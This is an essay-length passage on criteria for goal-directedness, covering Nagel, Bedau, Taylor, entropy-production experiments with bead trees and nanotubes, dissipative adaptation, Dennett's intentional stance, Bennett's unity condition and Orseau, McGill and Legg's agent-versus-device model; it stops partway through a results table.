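The 1943 classification would distinguish the marble from a thermostat or a bacterium by its source of energy, but a separate source is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal. The marble's behaviour is passive because the energy that returns it to the bottom came from whoever pushed it up the side. A thermostat draws on a separate supply, such as gas or mains electricity, and a bacterium draws on its food. A vulture that circles in rising air to stay aloft is also passive by this definition, yet hardly anyone would deny that it has goals. A bare metal wire glowing under a constant voltage does have a separate supply. If a draught cools the wire, its resistance falls, more current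 flows, and the extra heat partly makes up for the draught. The change in temperature controls power from outside the wire, yet the wire seems no more goal-directed than the marble.

Nagel's own solution was to require independent variables. At any moment, within limits, each variable that governs the system must be compatible with any value of the others. He did not say clearly which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several readings, mostly by modifying a pendulum, which is as aimless as the marble:

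- If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length changes with the temperature while gravity stays the same.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
- If those two forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes a real case. In Nagel's example, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release it, which keeps the blood at about 90% water. Each responds to the blood and neither responds to the other.
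- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, hardly any working goal-directed system qualifies, because what such a system does is match one to the other.

Nagel's last version allows the match as long as the system's own structure produces it and the laws of nature alone do not. His example is James Watt's governor for steam engines. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, explains that the governor has two metal balls that spin on a shaft and fly outwards as the engine speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the balls. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because if someone smashes the bowl, nothing will match the pushes any longer.

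This reply seems too quick. Disconnecting the governor removes only the link between the engine and the balls; the engine still runs and the balls can still spin. Smashing the bowl destroys what was pushing the marble back. A better version of Nagel's condition would require a separate link that carries information about the gap between the system's state and its goal, and that an experimenter could cut without stopping the disturbance or the means of correcting it. The thermostat meets this condition, since one can unplug the sensor and still run the heater, but the marble and the glowing wire do not. Powers's cardboard strip is a test for such a link.

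Bedau also argues that making a pendulum more complex cannot give it a goal. His example is a steel pendulum on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. A waterfall far outside the chamber drives the generator that powers the magnet. He is right that none of this gives the pendulum a goal, but none of his pendulums has a sensor that reads the bob's position and adjusts the magnet to bring it back. With such a sensor, calling the pendulum goal-directed would be no stranger than calling a thermostat goal-directed. The marble can therefore be excluded, but only if the experimenter looks at how the system works inside, which the 1943 essay was meant to avoid.

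### Taylor's objections and the pursuing car

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay's definitions were flawed, starting with that of behaviour. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, points out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also notes that the essay never defines the "correlation" with another object that is supposed to show a goal has been reached. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. A marble at rest is correlated with its bowl in this sense, so only the rule about energy prevents its roll from counting as purposeful.

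His best-known objection is that a nonexistent goal, like the salmon's dried-up stream, cannot send signals. Powers's version of feedback partly avoids this, because the system compares what it senses with an internal reference. A thermostat can be set to 20 °C when nothing in the house is at that temperature. But a setting on a scale is a very simple kind of absent goal. Someone looking for the fountain of youth is not reducing a measured distance to it, and it is hard to say what reading she is trying to correct.

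Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, answered Taylor with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sensors and controls steered the car instead of a human driver. Taylor conceded that their reply removed some of his difficulties and that he had not said what he took purpose to be. He still thought fundamental questions remained.

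When a car is chasing a man, it makes very little difference to the steering whether a human or a machine is driving. In both cases the wheel turns according to the angle between the car's heading and the man, so if he dodges left, the car goes left. Swerves and obstacles would probably not reveal who was driving. But a human driver who learns that the man is the driver's brother, or is not the person the driver was after, may brake, though the man's position on the road has not changed. The machine will carry on as long as its sensors receive the same signals. One could build a machine that checked faces too, but then one would have to ask what else might change the driver's mind. The example makes a good case that pursuit needs no mind, but it does not adequately show that nothing distinguishes the two pursuers. Testing that would also require disturbances that change what the system takes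 to be true, not only ones that push it off its path.

### What the marble might lack

Bedau draws a different lesson from the equilibrium problem. He thinks the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom has no value for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. He supports this with two cases that add value and change nothing else. In one, a creature keeps its balance with an organ in which a small ball rolls in a cup. In the other, a person puts a marble in a bowl on a shelf to check that the shelf is steady. The marble moves as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Putting it inside something merely complicated, such as a solar system with many moons, would not have the same result.

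According to Bedau, something is good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but the water does it no good because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools don't, though self-maintenance is one candidate. He also says that value is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and that this requirement may be met if somebody only believed or intended that the system would be of value. A thermostat that keeps running in an abandoned house could then still be goal-directed.

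If Bedau is right, the marble and the woodpecker differ in kind, because no number of extra variables can amount to a benefit. But the marble in the balance organ does not acquire a goal of its own. It becomes part of a creature that already had goals, much as a thermostat serves people who already wanted to be warm. The examples show that value makes the difference between having a function and having none, but not that a system with a sensor, a setting and a means of correction must benefit someone before we can say, descriptively, that it has a goal. Bedau's argument is strongest on whose goal it is, since the woodpecker gains something when it finds a grub, while the thermostat does not seem to gain anything when the room is warm.

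Feedback is still central to some current accounts of agency. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals. The blog post *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, by emptywheel, says that Tomasello's feedback control "works like a thermostat", but the definition it quotes from his earlier book also requires the individual to make informed decisions and monitor its own behaviour. The 2025 article likewise includes decisions about how best to pursue a goal in the present situation. A thermostat has a feedback loop, but it doesn't make such decisions or monitor its own behaviour. It has one response to a cold room, and if the boiler breaks, it cannot detect the fault and try something else.

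Commenting on Tomasello and his colleagues' earlier use of the thermostat as an example, Perner and Doherty argue that a thermostat can register that its goal has been reached, and a plant can turn towards the light, without an explicit representation of the goal directing what it does. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) accordingly treats agents as only a subset of goal-directed systems. *A Matter of Time* (2026) instead attributes the thermostat's shortcoming to somebody outside it having chosen its variables, sensor and standard of success, whereas an organism has to produce and maintain its own means of measurement and control.

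In a second article, *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello describes "qualitatively distinct agentive architectures" that appeared one after another on the evolutionary line to humans. On that view, a person and a thermostat can share the negative feedback loop and still differ in kind, because the person's feedback controls the choice of what to do and the check on how well it is going, as well as things like temperature or distance.

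## Working out how much thermodynamics explains

A thermostat, a bacterium and a person may differ in what their feedback controls, but all three obey the laws of thermodynamics. Some researchers think these laws explain the goals of such systems as well as limiting what they can do. They argue that driven systems tend to move towards states in which they use up energy faster, and that goals arise from this tendency. The bead tree is one of the best-known pieces of evidence for this view.

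### What it costs to reach one end from many starts

A system that reaches the same end from many starting points loses information about where it began. Samengo (2017) builds a general argument on this in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. A football may start anywhere in the stadium and finish in the goal. The ball has fewer possible final positions than initial ones, so the entropy of its position has fallen. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present also fixes the past. The information about where the ball started must therefore have passed elsewhere, such as into the players' memories or the warmth of the grass. A system that repeatedly reaches its goal needs a steady supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder. Animals, for example, take in glucose and oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, water and heat.

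Whether the entropy falls depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that works a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. All the gas ends up on the left, wherever the molecules started. If the system is the gas alone, its entropy falls, and an observer might say that the gas wants to shrink. If the system includes the demon's memory, the entropy stays the same, because the memory records where each molecule came from.

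Landauer's bound gives the minimum price of getting rid of such a record. Erasing one bit, which is a choice between two equally likely states, gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Suppose a system reaches a single end from any of 1,024 equally likely starts. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it loses 10 bits, and at 300 kelvin it must give off at least

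10 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × ln 2 = 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

A 2-kilowatt heater gives off about 7 × 10²² times the minimum heat every second. Even a 5-gram marble rolling 1 centimetre down the side of a bowl turns about 0.0005 joules into heat, more than 10¹⁶ times the minimum. The bound may matter for a molecular machine inside a cell, but it cannot help us distinguish between marbles, thermostats and people.

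Samengo also argues the converse, that we can ascribe a goal to any process that lowers a system's entropy. This criterion is too broad, since even a cooling cup of tea loses entropy. Samengo accepts that observers ascribe goals only when doing so makes the system easier to predict. In that case, a fall in entropy is necessary for pursuing a goal but not sufficient.

### The bead tree experiments

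Kondepudi and colleagues put 10 to 60 chromium beads, each 4 millimetres across, into 60 millilitres of oil in a dish 15 centimetres wide. One electrode hung about 4 centimetres above the oil, and the other was a metal ring in the oil. They applied 15 to 30 kilovolts, and a current of 25 to 100 microamperes flowed. At 26 kilovolts, 50 microamperes and a room temperature of 295 kelvin, the rate of entropy production is

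VI/T = (26,000 × 0.00005)/295 = 0.0044 joules per kelvin per second.

A resting person produces about 75 times as much.

Above a threshold voltage, the beads left the centre of the dish and gathered into strings. When one string touched the ring, the current jumped and a swaying tree formed. The trees' shapes varied greatly between trials, but at a given voltage they all reached virtually the same rate of entropy production.

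In the first test of where a tree would go, the researchers moved the upper electrode off centre and used two plastic gates to keep the foot of an unbranched tree on a part of the ring where it drew less current. When they opened a gate, the tree moved along the ring to a place where it drew more. They also let a tree settle, then dislodged it by tilting the dish about 5 degrees for 5 seconds. It returned to the same place once the dish was level. When they coated part of the ring with a high-resistance material, a tree moved up to the edge of the coating and then backed away.

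The trees also repaired themselves. When the researchers broke off a branch or cut away a segment, the loose beads rejoined the tree. Its shape sometimes changed, but its entropy production returned to the earlier value. In another test, the researchers laid out 20 beads as several short trees and tilted the dish for 10 seconds to break them up. The beads tended to regroup into longer trees, often of four beads instead of two. Longer trees drew more current, and a single tree of 20 beads drew the most.

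The tree reaches the same rate of entropy production by different routes and recovers from several kinds of interference, which are good grounds for a descriptive goal claim. But none of the reported tests required the tree to take a detour that first reduced the current. An experimenter could test this by coating a short stretch of the ring between a tree and the place where it would draw most current. A tree that responds only to local forces would stop at the coating, whereas a person will walk away from a shop to reach the bridge that leads to it. The researchers also did not make the tree lose current when it approached the electrode, the way an omission schedule makes an animal lose food when it approaches the food.

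De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, cite the 2015 experiments as evidence that a tree can cross regions with little charge to reach regions with more. But the gated tree started in a region with little charge, so it only had to leave that region. If a tree left a fairly good position and crossed a worse one to reach a better one, that would be much stronger evidence that something in the tree represents the better position.

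### The forces that move the tree

The 2015 experiments left the motion unexplained because the beads, the oil and the electric field all affect one another. De Bari and colleagues then studied a simpler movement, in which a tree with its foot held in place swings from side to side for hours. This is odd if the tree is moving toward the spot with the most current, because it should stop there.

They suggest that the tree uses up the charge around it. Charge from the upper electrode collects on the surface of the oil, and the tip of the tree drains it away to the ring. More charge is then left to the sides than under the tip, and electrical attraction pulls the tip towards it. By the time the tip has drained the new area, charge has built up again in the old one. In their model, the acceleration of the bead at the tip is

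a = −βv + μ(dE/dx) + qE

where v is the bead's velocity, β the drag of the oil, E the electric field at the bead, q the bead's charge and μ its dipole moment, a measure of how far its positive and negative charges have separated. Neither the total current nor entropy production appears among the forces.

The model predicted that a tree held still by a magnet would move off unusually fast when released, because charge would have built up out of its reach. In seven trials, the first swing after release had an average top speed of 8.3 millimetres per second, compared with 6.8 for later swings, and the first swing was faster in six of the seven. The experiment was small, and the model covers one bead moving along a line, so it does not yet reproduce a journey round the dish. But the model does show how a tree could move towards more current without anything in it registering how much current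 it draws.

De Bari and colleagues also compared a freely swinging tree with one held near the electrode, where the current peaks during a swing. After they subtracted the current that flowed by other routes, the swinging tree's current averaged 0.51 of the highest value and the stationary tree's averaged 0.35. They take this as support for the idea that the system favours higher entropy production. But the effect on the whole dish was probably small, since in earlier work a tree added only about 0.2 microamperes to a background of 10.5.

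If De Bari and colleagues are right, the tree has no separate sensor that we could unplug, because the tip carries away the same charge that attracts it. In this respect, the tree is more like the marble than the thermostat.

In their 2020 review, Kondepudi and colleagues instead group the bead tree with living organisms and set machines apart. They argue that organisms and bead trees form by themselves and could not exist without producing entropy, whereas engineers design machines from outside and try to reduce the entropy they produce. They also describe floating pellets of benzoquinone, a chemical that propels itself across water as it dissolves. The pellets gather into a flock that tends to move towards water with less benzoquinone in it, where they dissolve faster and produce more entropy. The flock also moves towards a hot probe and away from a cold one.

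In *Review Reports*, the journal's published referee comments on this paper, one referee rejected the division between machines and organisms because the same conservation laws and entropy equations describe a living thing and a chemical reactor. That seems right as far as thermodynamics goes. A bead tree assembles itself and a thermostat doesn't, but that difference is in how each came to exist, and something that assembles itself may still want nothing.

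### Nanotubes and the choice of boundary

The voltage and temperature in the bead experiments barely changed, so the current, the dish's conductance and the rate of entropy production, VI/T, all rose and fell together. The experiments therefore equally support saying that the tree moves toward more current, less resistance or more entropy production. Kondepudi and his co-authors acknowledge this, and chose entropy production because it applies to every system out of equilibrium. Finding out which description is best would require a circuit in which these quantities don't all rise and fall together.

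Belkin, Hubler and Bezryadin (2015), in *Self-Assembled Wiggling Nano-Structures and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*, used such a circuit. They suspended carbon nanotubes in toluene between two electrodes 10 millimetres apart and connected an ordinary resistor in series. If the supply voltage is U, the resistor has resistance Rₛ and the fluid has resistance R, the heat produced in the fluid each second is

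P = U²R/(Rₛ + R)².

When R is very large, hardly any current flows, and when it is very small, the resistor takes nearly all the power. The power heating the fluid is greatest when the two resistances are equal, at U²/4Rₛ. One run used 400 volts and a 100-megohm resistor, so the maximum was 0.4 milliwatts.

The fluid's resistance began at least 1,000 times higher than the resistor's. The nanotubes lined up into chains, which often collapsed and re-formed, until the heating reached its maximum and a stable network joined the electrodes. The researchers tried resistors whose resistances spanned three orders of magnitude, and the fluid's resistance moved towards the resistor's in each case. Sometimes the nanotubes formed a cloud with arms that touched the far electrode, drew back and touched it again. After about an hour, this motion stopped just as the heating reached its maximum. Other runs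 failed when the field was so weak that the nanotubes sank, when it was so strong that the fluid churned or the first chains burned out, or when there were too few nanotubes to form an adequate network.

Belkin and his co-authors conclude that the fluid evolves towards maximum entropy production, but "the fluid lowers its resistance" is a better summary because it also describes what happened after the maximum. The chains went on slowly thickening, so the fluid's resistance dropped below the resistor's. If it fell to a quarter of the resistor's, the heating of the fluid would drop to 64% of its maximum, while the heating of the whole circuit would rise by 60%. The later thickening does not refute their conclusion, because the drift was slow and the heating of the fluid stayed close to its maximum for most of the experiment.

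One could answer that the system maximises the entropy production of the whole circuit. That would be greatest if the fluid had no resistance, but its resistance never reaches zero. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, accept that any such principle must specify whether it means the entropy produced in the structure, in the energy source or in both. Samengo's point about boundaries therefore applies to a real circuit as well as to an imaginary demon.

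Han and colleagues connected two samples of silver particles in parallel, with one resistor limiting the current to both. Usually only one sample formed a conducting bundle, and entropy production in the other fell almost to zero. The samples share a voltage, so a bundle in one lowers it for both. If the first sample's resistance falls to a tenth of the resistor's, for example, only about an eleventh of the supply voltage is left across the second. The researchers compare this to natural selection and say the path with the highest entropy production survives. But this mechanism favours whichever sample conducts first, even if the other would have conducted better. The particles also have no offspring to inherit a successful arrangement.

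### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has proposed a more general mechanism, called dissipative adaptation, that doesn't require copying or inheritance. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) consider a large collection of particles in surroundings at a steady temperature. A changing external force, called the drive, does work on the particles, and they pass energy to the surroundings as heat. The researchers ask which arrangement the particles are likely to end up in.

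The argument starts from a result by Gavin Crooks. If a sequence of events gives off heat Q, the reverse sequence, with the drive also reversed, is less likely by a factor of e^(Q/kT), because the surroundings would have to give the heat back. For instance, a rearrangement that gives off 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

Perunov and his co-authors then compare two outcomes, B and C, that can follow from the same starting arrangement. With some simplifying assumptions, they find that

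ln[p(B)/p(C)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where p is the probability of an outcome and each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. The return probability r is the chance of getting back to the start with the drive reversed. It is higher when the barriers along the way are low, which also makes the outcome easier to reach in the first place. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way, in units of kT, and Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies between runs. If B and C have the same Ω and r, the more likely outcome is the one whose formation gives off more heat more reliably.

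They illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three places in a row. All three start with the same energy, and a barrier of height D stands on each side of the middle one. The drive raises and lowers the left-hand place and its barrier together, so the climb from there back to the middle is always the same. When the left-hand barrier is at its lowest, a hop to the left gives off D/2 of heat and is e^(D/2kT) times as likely as a hop to the right, which gives off none. If D is 10kT, the hop to the left is 148 times as likely at that moment and about 27 times as likely on average over a full cycle. The drive helps the particle over the barrier, and the energy that escapes as heat is no longer available to take the particle back.

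Some arrangements of matter absorb more work from a given drive than others, just as a swing gains more energy from pushes that match its rhythm. Over time, a driven system might therefore settle into arrangements that look fitted to its drive. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found this pattern in a simple quantum model, where the most favoured state was the one the system reached by absorbing the most work and then giving off the most heat.

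The theory has several limits, some of which its proponents state. Perunov and his co-authors point out that calculating the return probabilities exactly would require knowing the rate of every possible transition, and with that knowledge one might as well simulate the whole system. They also do not predict that dissipation reaches a maximum. A system can dissipate a great deal of energy by cycling through the same states, which raises Ψ and Φ together and makes no outcome more likely. Even when Ψ − Φ favours one outcome, differences in disorder or in the barriers may favour another.

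The equation counts heat given off on the way to an outcome, not heat given off afterwards. For example, squeezing a sheet of bubble wrap does work on it, and each pop is hard to undo, but the popped sheet absorbs less work than the original. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports a similar result from a simulation of toy chemical reactions by Kachman, Owen and England. Absorbing more work allowed the system to change irreversibly, but it ended in states that were less able to absorb work than the earlier ones. So a system that undergoes dissipative adaptation won't necessarily go on to seek energy.

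Kondepudi and his co-authors say the bead tree's behaviour is consistent with England's work, but they don't calculate any of the four terms for it. The theory also explains living things only in part. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a campfire and a bacterium both dissipate a lot of energy. The theory can distinguish work that builds an organised state from wasted work, but it doesn't specify what arrangement of parts keeps a bacterium's dissipation under control while a fire's grows unchecked. A physical account of the bacterium's goals would have to include that arrangement.

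### Whether entropy production is the goal

A stronger claim is that driven systems have maximum entropy production as their goal. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) states that, of the possible patterns of flow in a system far from equilibrium, the stable one produces the most entropy. The principle has had some success. Han and colleagues cite calculations by Paltridge, who assumed that the Earth's atmosphere maximises entropy production and obtained temperatures that roughly matched measurements.

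But the resistor that warms up under a constant voltage does the opposite. Ilya Prigogine showed that close to equilibrium, where flows are proportional to the forces driving them, a system settles into the state with the lowest entropy production its constraints allow. Defenders can restrict the principle to systems further from equilibrium, but they then need to tell in advance which systems it covers. Kondepudi and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that no established theory identifies which systems evolve towards higher entropy production. In their 2020 review, they remain "largely agnostic" about whether such a principle drives biological evolution.

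Ray and Boyd (2025), in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production*, looked for a general rule in systems that jump at random between states. In their models, an external pump drives some of the jumps, much as chemical fuel in cells drives reactions that would otherwise hardly happen. They compared the steady state with every other way of spreading probability over the states, and found that in general it produced neither the most entropy nor the least. In randomly generated networks with many states and many links between them, the steady state's entropy production came close to the minimum as the networks grew. Sparsely linked networks became less efficient.

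This rules out a law that every driven system maximises entropy production in Ray and Boyd's sense, but it doesn't quite address the version in the *Maximum Entropy Production Principle*. Their maximum is infinite, because entropy rises infinitely fast at the instant when probability begins to flow into an empty state, and no steady state could match that. The claim that nature picks the most dissipative of several stable patterns is narrower. Even so, the networks that end near the minimum make it hard to believe in a general tendency towards the maximum.

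The evidence for a maximum is weak even in the bead tree. Kondepudi and his co-authors say that no experiment could establish whether the tree reaches the highest possible value, because the beads have too many possible arrangements. Another referee in *Review Reports* proposed a partial test: building structures by hand that might conduct better than the ones that form naturally, such as a tree with a trunk two beads wide or with branches that join up. If these conducted better but fell apart when the current came on, or never formed by themselves, that would count against a maximum. The referee also advised claiming only that the system moves to states of higher entropy production. That weaker claim fits the experiments, but it describes a direction of change, and many things that change in a regular direction have no goal.

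Entropy production is an even less plausible goal for a person. An 800-gram loaf of bread contains about 8 million joules. Someone who gives off 100 watts takes nearly a day to turn that energy into heat, while a fire would take well under an hour. If the woman on her way to the shop were maximising entropy production, she would do better to burn the bread than to eat it. A defender might say that eating keeps her alive to use more energy later. But if the principle allows any amount of delay, it fits almost anything she does and no longer explains why she went out for bread.

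### Theories that derive goals from dissipation

The most ambitious recent attempt is Fagan's *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), which defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work a system produces per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Fagan compares intelligent behaviour to convection cells, which form because they carry heat more effectively than still liquid. He argues that goal-directed control is likewise "inevitable" where there are lasting differences in energy, because such control is the most efficient way for a system to use them up.

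Fagan's mathematics does not derive the goals, however. Fagan first calculates the total physical effect that a system has on its surroundings, then uses a projection operator to pick out the part relevant to the goal. Somebody has to choose that operator. When a woman brings home bread, one operator would pick out the bread reaching her home, and another would pick out the heat she adds to the street. The physics is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which of the two she was trying to do. The claim of inevitability also depends on a general tendency towards faster dissipation, which Ray and Boyd did not find.

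Fagan also proposes a measure of consciousness, the goal-directed work that a system supports for each unit of information it preserves. The article describes this as strictly an operational property, so a high score would not show that a system has experiences. (The free energy principle, another theory that links physics to purpose, concerns a statistical quantity and not the energy available to do work.)

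*Illuminating the Three Dogmas* finds a related gap in Aguilera and Barandiaran's 2024 model of autonomous agency. The model includes a structure that makes dissipation productive, but it depends on a "charger" supplied from outside and on a geometry chosen to have that effect. The model shows how such an agent could work once it exists, but does not explain where the arrangement came from.

Thermodynamics may not be needed to describe a system as goal-directed. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) objects that Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium definition of a goal excludes both the marble and the creatures in Lenia, a computer simulation. These creatures are moving patterns that meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness, although their simulated world has no explicit energy. The computer running Lenia uses electricity, but we can't learn from its power consumption what state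 a pattern tends to return to. The article suggests ranking systems by the complexity of the states they settle into, which would put the marble at the simple end. The marble would then differ in degree from more complex systems, but only in the descriptive sense of having a goal, since a pattern can return to a complicated state without representing or wanting it.

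## Comparing goal-based and mechanical predictions

Another way to assess the claim that a system has a certain goal is to see whether it helps us predict what the system will do. Suppose one observer makes predictions by assuming the system has that goal, and another by working out how its parts respond to what happens to them. If the first observer predicts better, or equally well with far less effort, that seems to be a reason to accept the claim. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this idea, and computer scientists have since found ways to quantify it.

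### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction, which it calls stances. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore what the thing is made of and assume it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will act to satisfy those desires given those beliefs.

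The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people will do. If we overhear someone on the telephone asking a person to bring the boss home to dinner and buy wine on the way, we can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. Imaginary Martians who could track every particle might predict the same thing, but they would have to calculate every turn and near-collision along the route. Dennett thinks that even if they predicted exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he telephoned an order for 500 shares, they would miss the fact that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

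Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it has them in the fullest sense. He excludes objects such as a lectern, although this criterion seems to let in everything. We could say that the lectern keeps still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we would have chosen that belief and desire to fit what we already knew it would do. The same reasoning excludes the marble.

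Dennett counts the thermostat as the simplest case of a believer, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He concedes that these beliefs are hardly about heat at all, because the same mechanism attached to other equipment could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving the thermostat a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the thermostat could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised, and its internal states become more specifically about the warmth of this room. Dennett finds no point in the series where real belief begins, and concludes that thermostats and people differ enormously, but only in degree.

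A difference in kind can still arise gradually. The improved thermostat may need a different sort of explanation because it can reach the same conclusion from a thermometer, a shiver or a map. The original thermostat has only one source of evidence and one response to it.

### Whether the patterns are real

Some critics took Dennett to mean that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) answers them with an idea from information theory. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture consists of ten identical rows in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, describing that pattern takes far fewer bits, even with a list of a few dots that break it. Random dots have no description shorter than the full list. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if a shorter description exists,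 whether or not anyone has found it.

He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a single rule about their neighbours. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid, and an assembly of these patterns, made up of around 10 trillion cells, could work as a computer and play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what move White ought to make. The second method sometimes fails because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

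Dennett accepts that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same woman, disagree about some of what she will do next, and be right about equally often. He thinks no deeper fact would then settle which of them had found her real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this view commits Dennett to the reality of beliefs, and proposes a stricter test: a system has a pattern if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would help to exclude interpretations in which the interpreter, rather than the system, supplies most of the pattern.

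### When a goal adds to the mechanism

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's view but thought Dennett was too ready to attribute beliefs and desires to the thermostat. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers a thermostat set to 68 °F. Its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F, and this one mechanism explains everything the supposed goal explains. Bennett concludes that the claim about what the thermostat wants may be stimulating but is false, and that we should reject it. He proposes a unity condition: a system has real beliefs and desires only if a single goal unites some class of its behaviour that no single mechanism unites.

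An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These occasions may have nothing in common except that each time the animal had evidence that the movement would get it food. Someone who notices this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if it has to use a method nobody has seen it use before. By contrast, if a chameleon's tongue strikes turned out to depend only on a simple link between the position of the fly and the direction of the tongue, most of us would feel that we had been wrong to talk about what the chameleon thought.

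Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, explains how to test whether a behavior is better explained by a goal or by a mechanism. Suppose an animal calls out whenever a black patch appears in a clear sky. The patch may simply trigger the call, or the animal may think that a predator is near and want to protect its group. An experimenter can vary the circumstances and see what else produces the call. If one smell or sound is present every time, a reflex is enough to explain the call. If dozens of different stimuli produce it, and all they share is that they are evidence of a predator, belief explains it better.

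Christopher Peacocke objects that, under this condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies could never really be trying to catch them. Bennett replies that a creature can meet the condition with a single movement, as long as many kinds of evidence can prompt it. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuition that the creature has thoughts about flies. This reply is reasonable, but it will not persuade people who do have that intuition.

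A more serious problem is coincidence. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All of them happen to have the same system of local government, and no other city he knows has it. It is therefore true that Joe hates every city he knows with that system, but this gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next one he visits. Likewise, an animal's unrelated reflexes might happen to bring it food, even though food-seeking explains none of them. Bennett therefore requires some reason why the animal has mechanisms that bring it food. Natural selection can provide one, and so can learning, since an animal that learns will drop a method that stops working and adopt one that succeeds.

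The bead tree fails the unity condition if De Bari and colleagues are right about the forces on it, because one mechanism, the attraction of nearby charge, explains its movements. The person on her way to buy bread easily meets the condition, because she could learn that the shop is shut from a sign on the door, a phone call or a neighbour's remark, which have almost nothing physical in common. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts that talk of beliefs can be more or less justified, but points out that for some things it can still be not justified at all.

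### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal with some rate of error. Each family of models starts with a probability of one half. If the device family gives the observed movements a probability D and the agent family gives them a probability A, Bayes' rule says that

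P(agent) = A/(A + D).

Because A and D are tiny, the researchers report the negative log likelihoods −ln A and −ln D. A lower number means a better prediction, and e raised to the difference between the two numbers gives the odds.

The method was tested on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on whether the cell ahead contains a wall, nothing or one of the balloons. There are therefore 4 × 6 = 24 situations, and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible tables giving one move for each situation. The device family covers all of these tables and allows for random departures from them. In a new situation, it gives each move a probability of one quarter. If the triangle has made the same move all n times it has been in a situation, the family gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4)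 the next time.

An agent's goal is one of the four balloons, each equally likely at the start. The researchers calculate the best moves towards each balloon from every square. An agent with error rate ε makes one of these moves with probability 1 − ε. Since ε is unknown, they average over all values from 0 to 1. For a given goal, after k best moves in a row, the probability of another is (k + 1)/(k + 2).

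The agent family can therefore learn about one goal and one error rate from the whole route, while the device family has to learn the response to each situation separately. This is close to Bennett's idea that a goal can unite behaviour that would otherwise take many separate rules to describe. Orseau and colleagues obtained these scores, from which the odds follow:

| Movement | Device | Agent | Odds |
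|---|---:|---:|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for agent |
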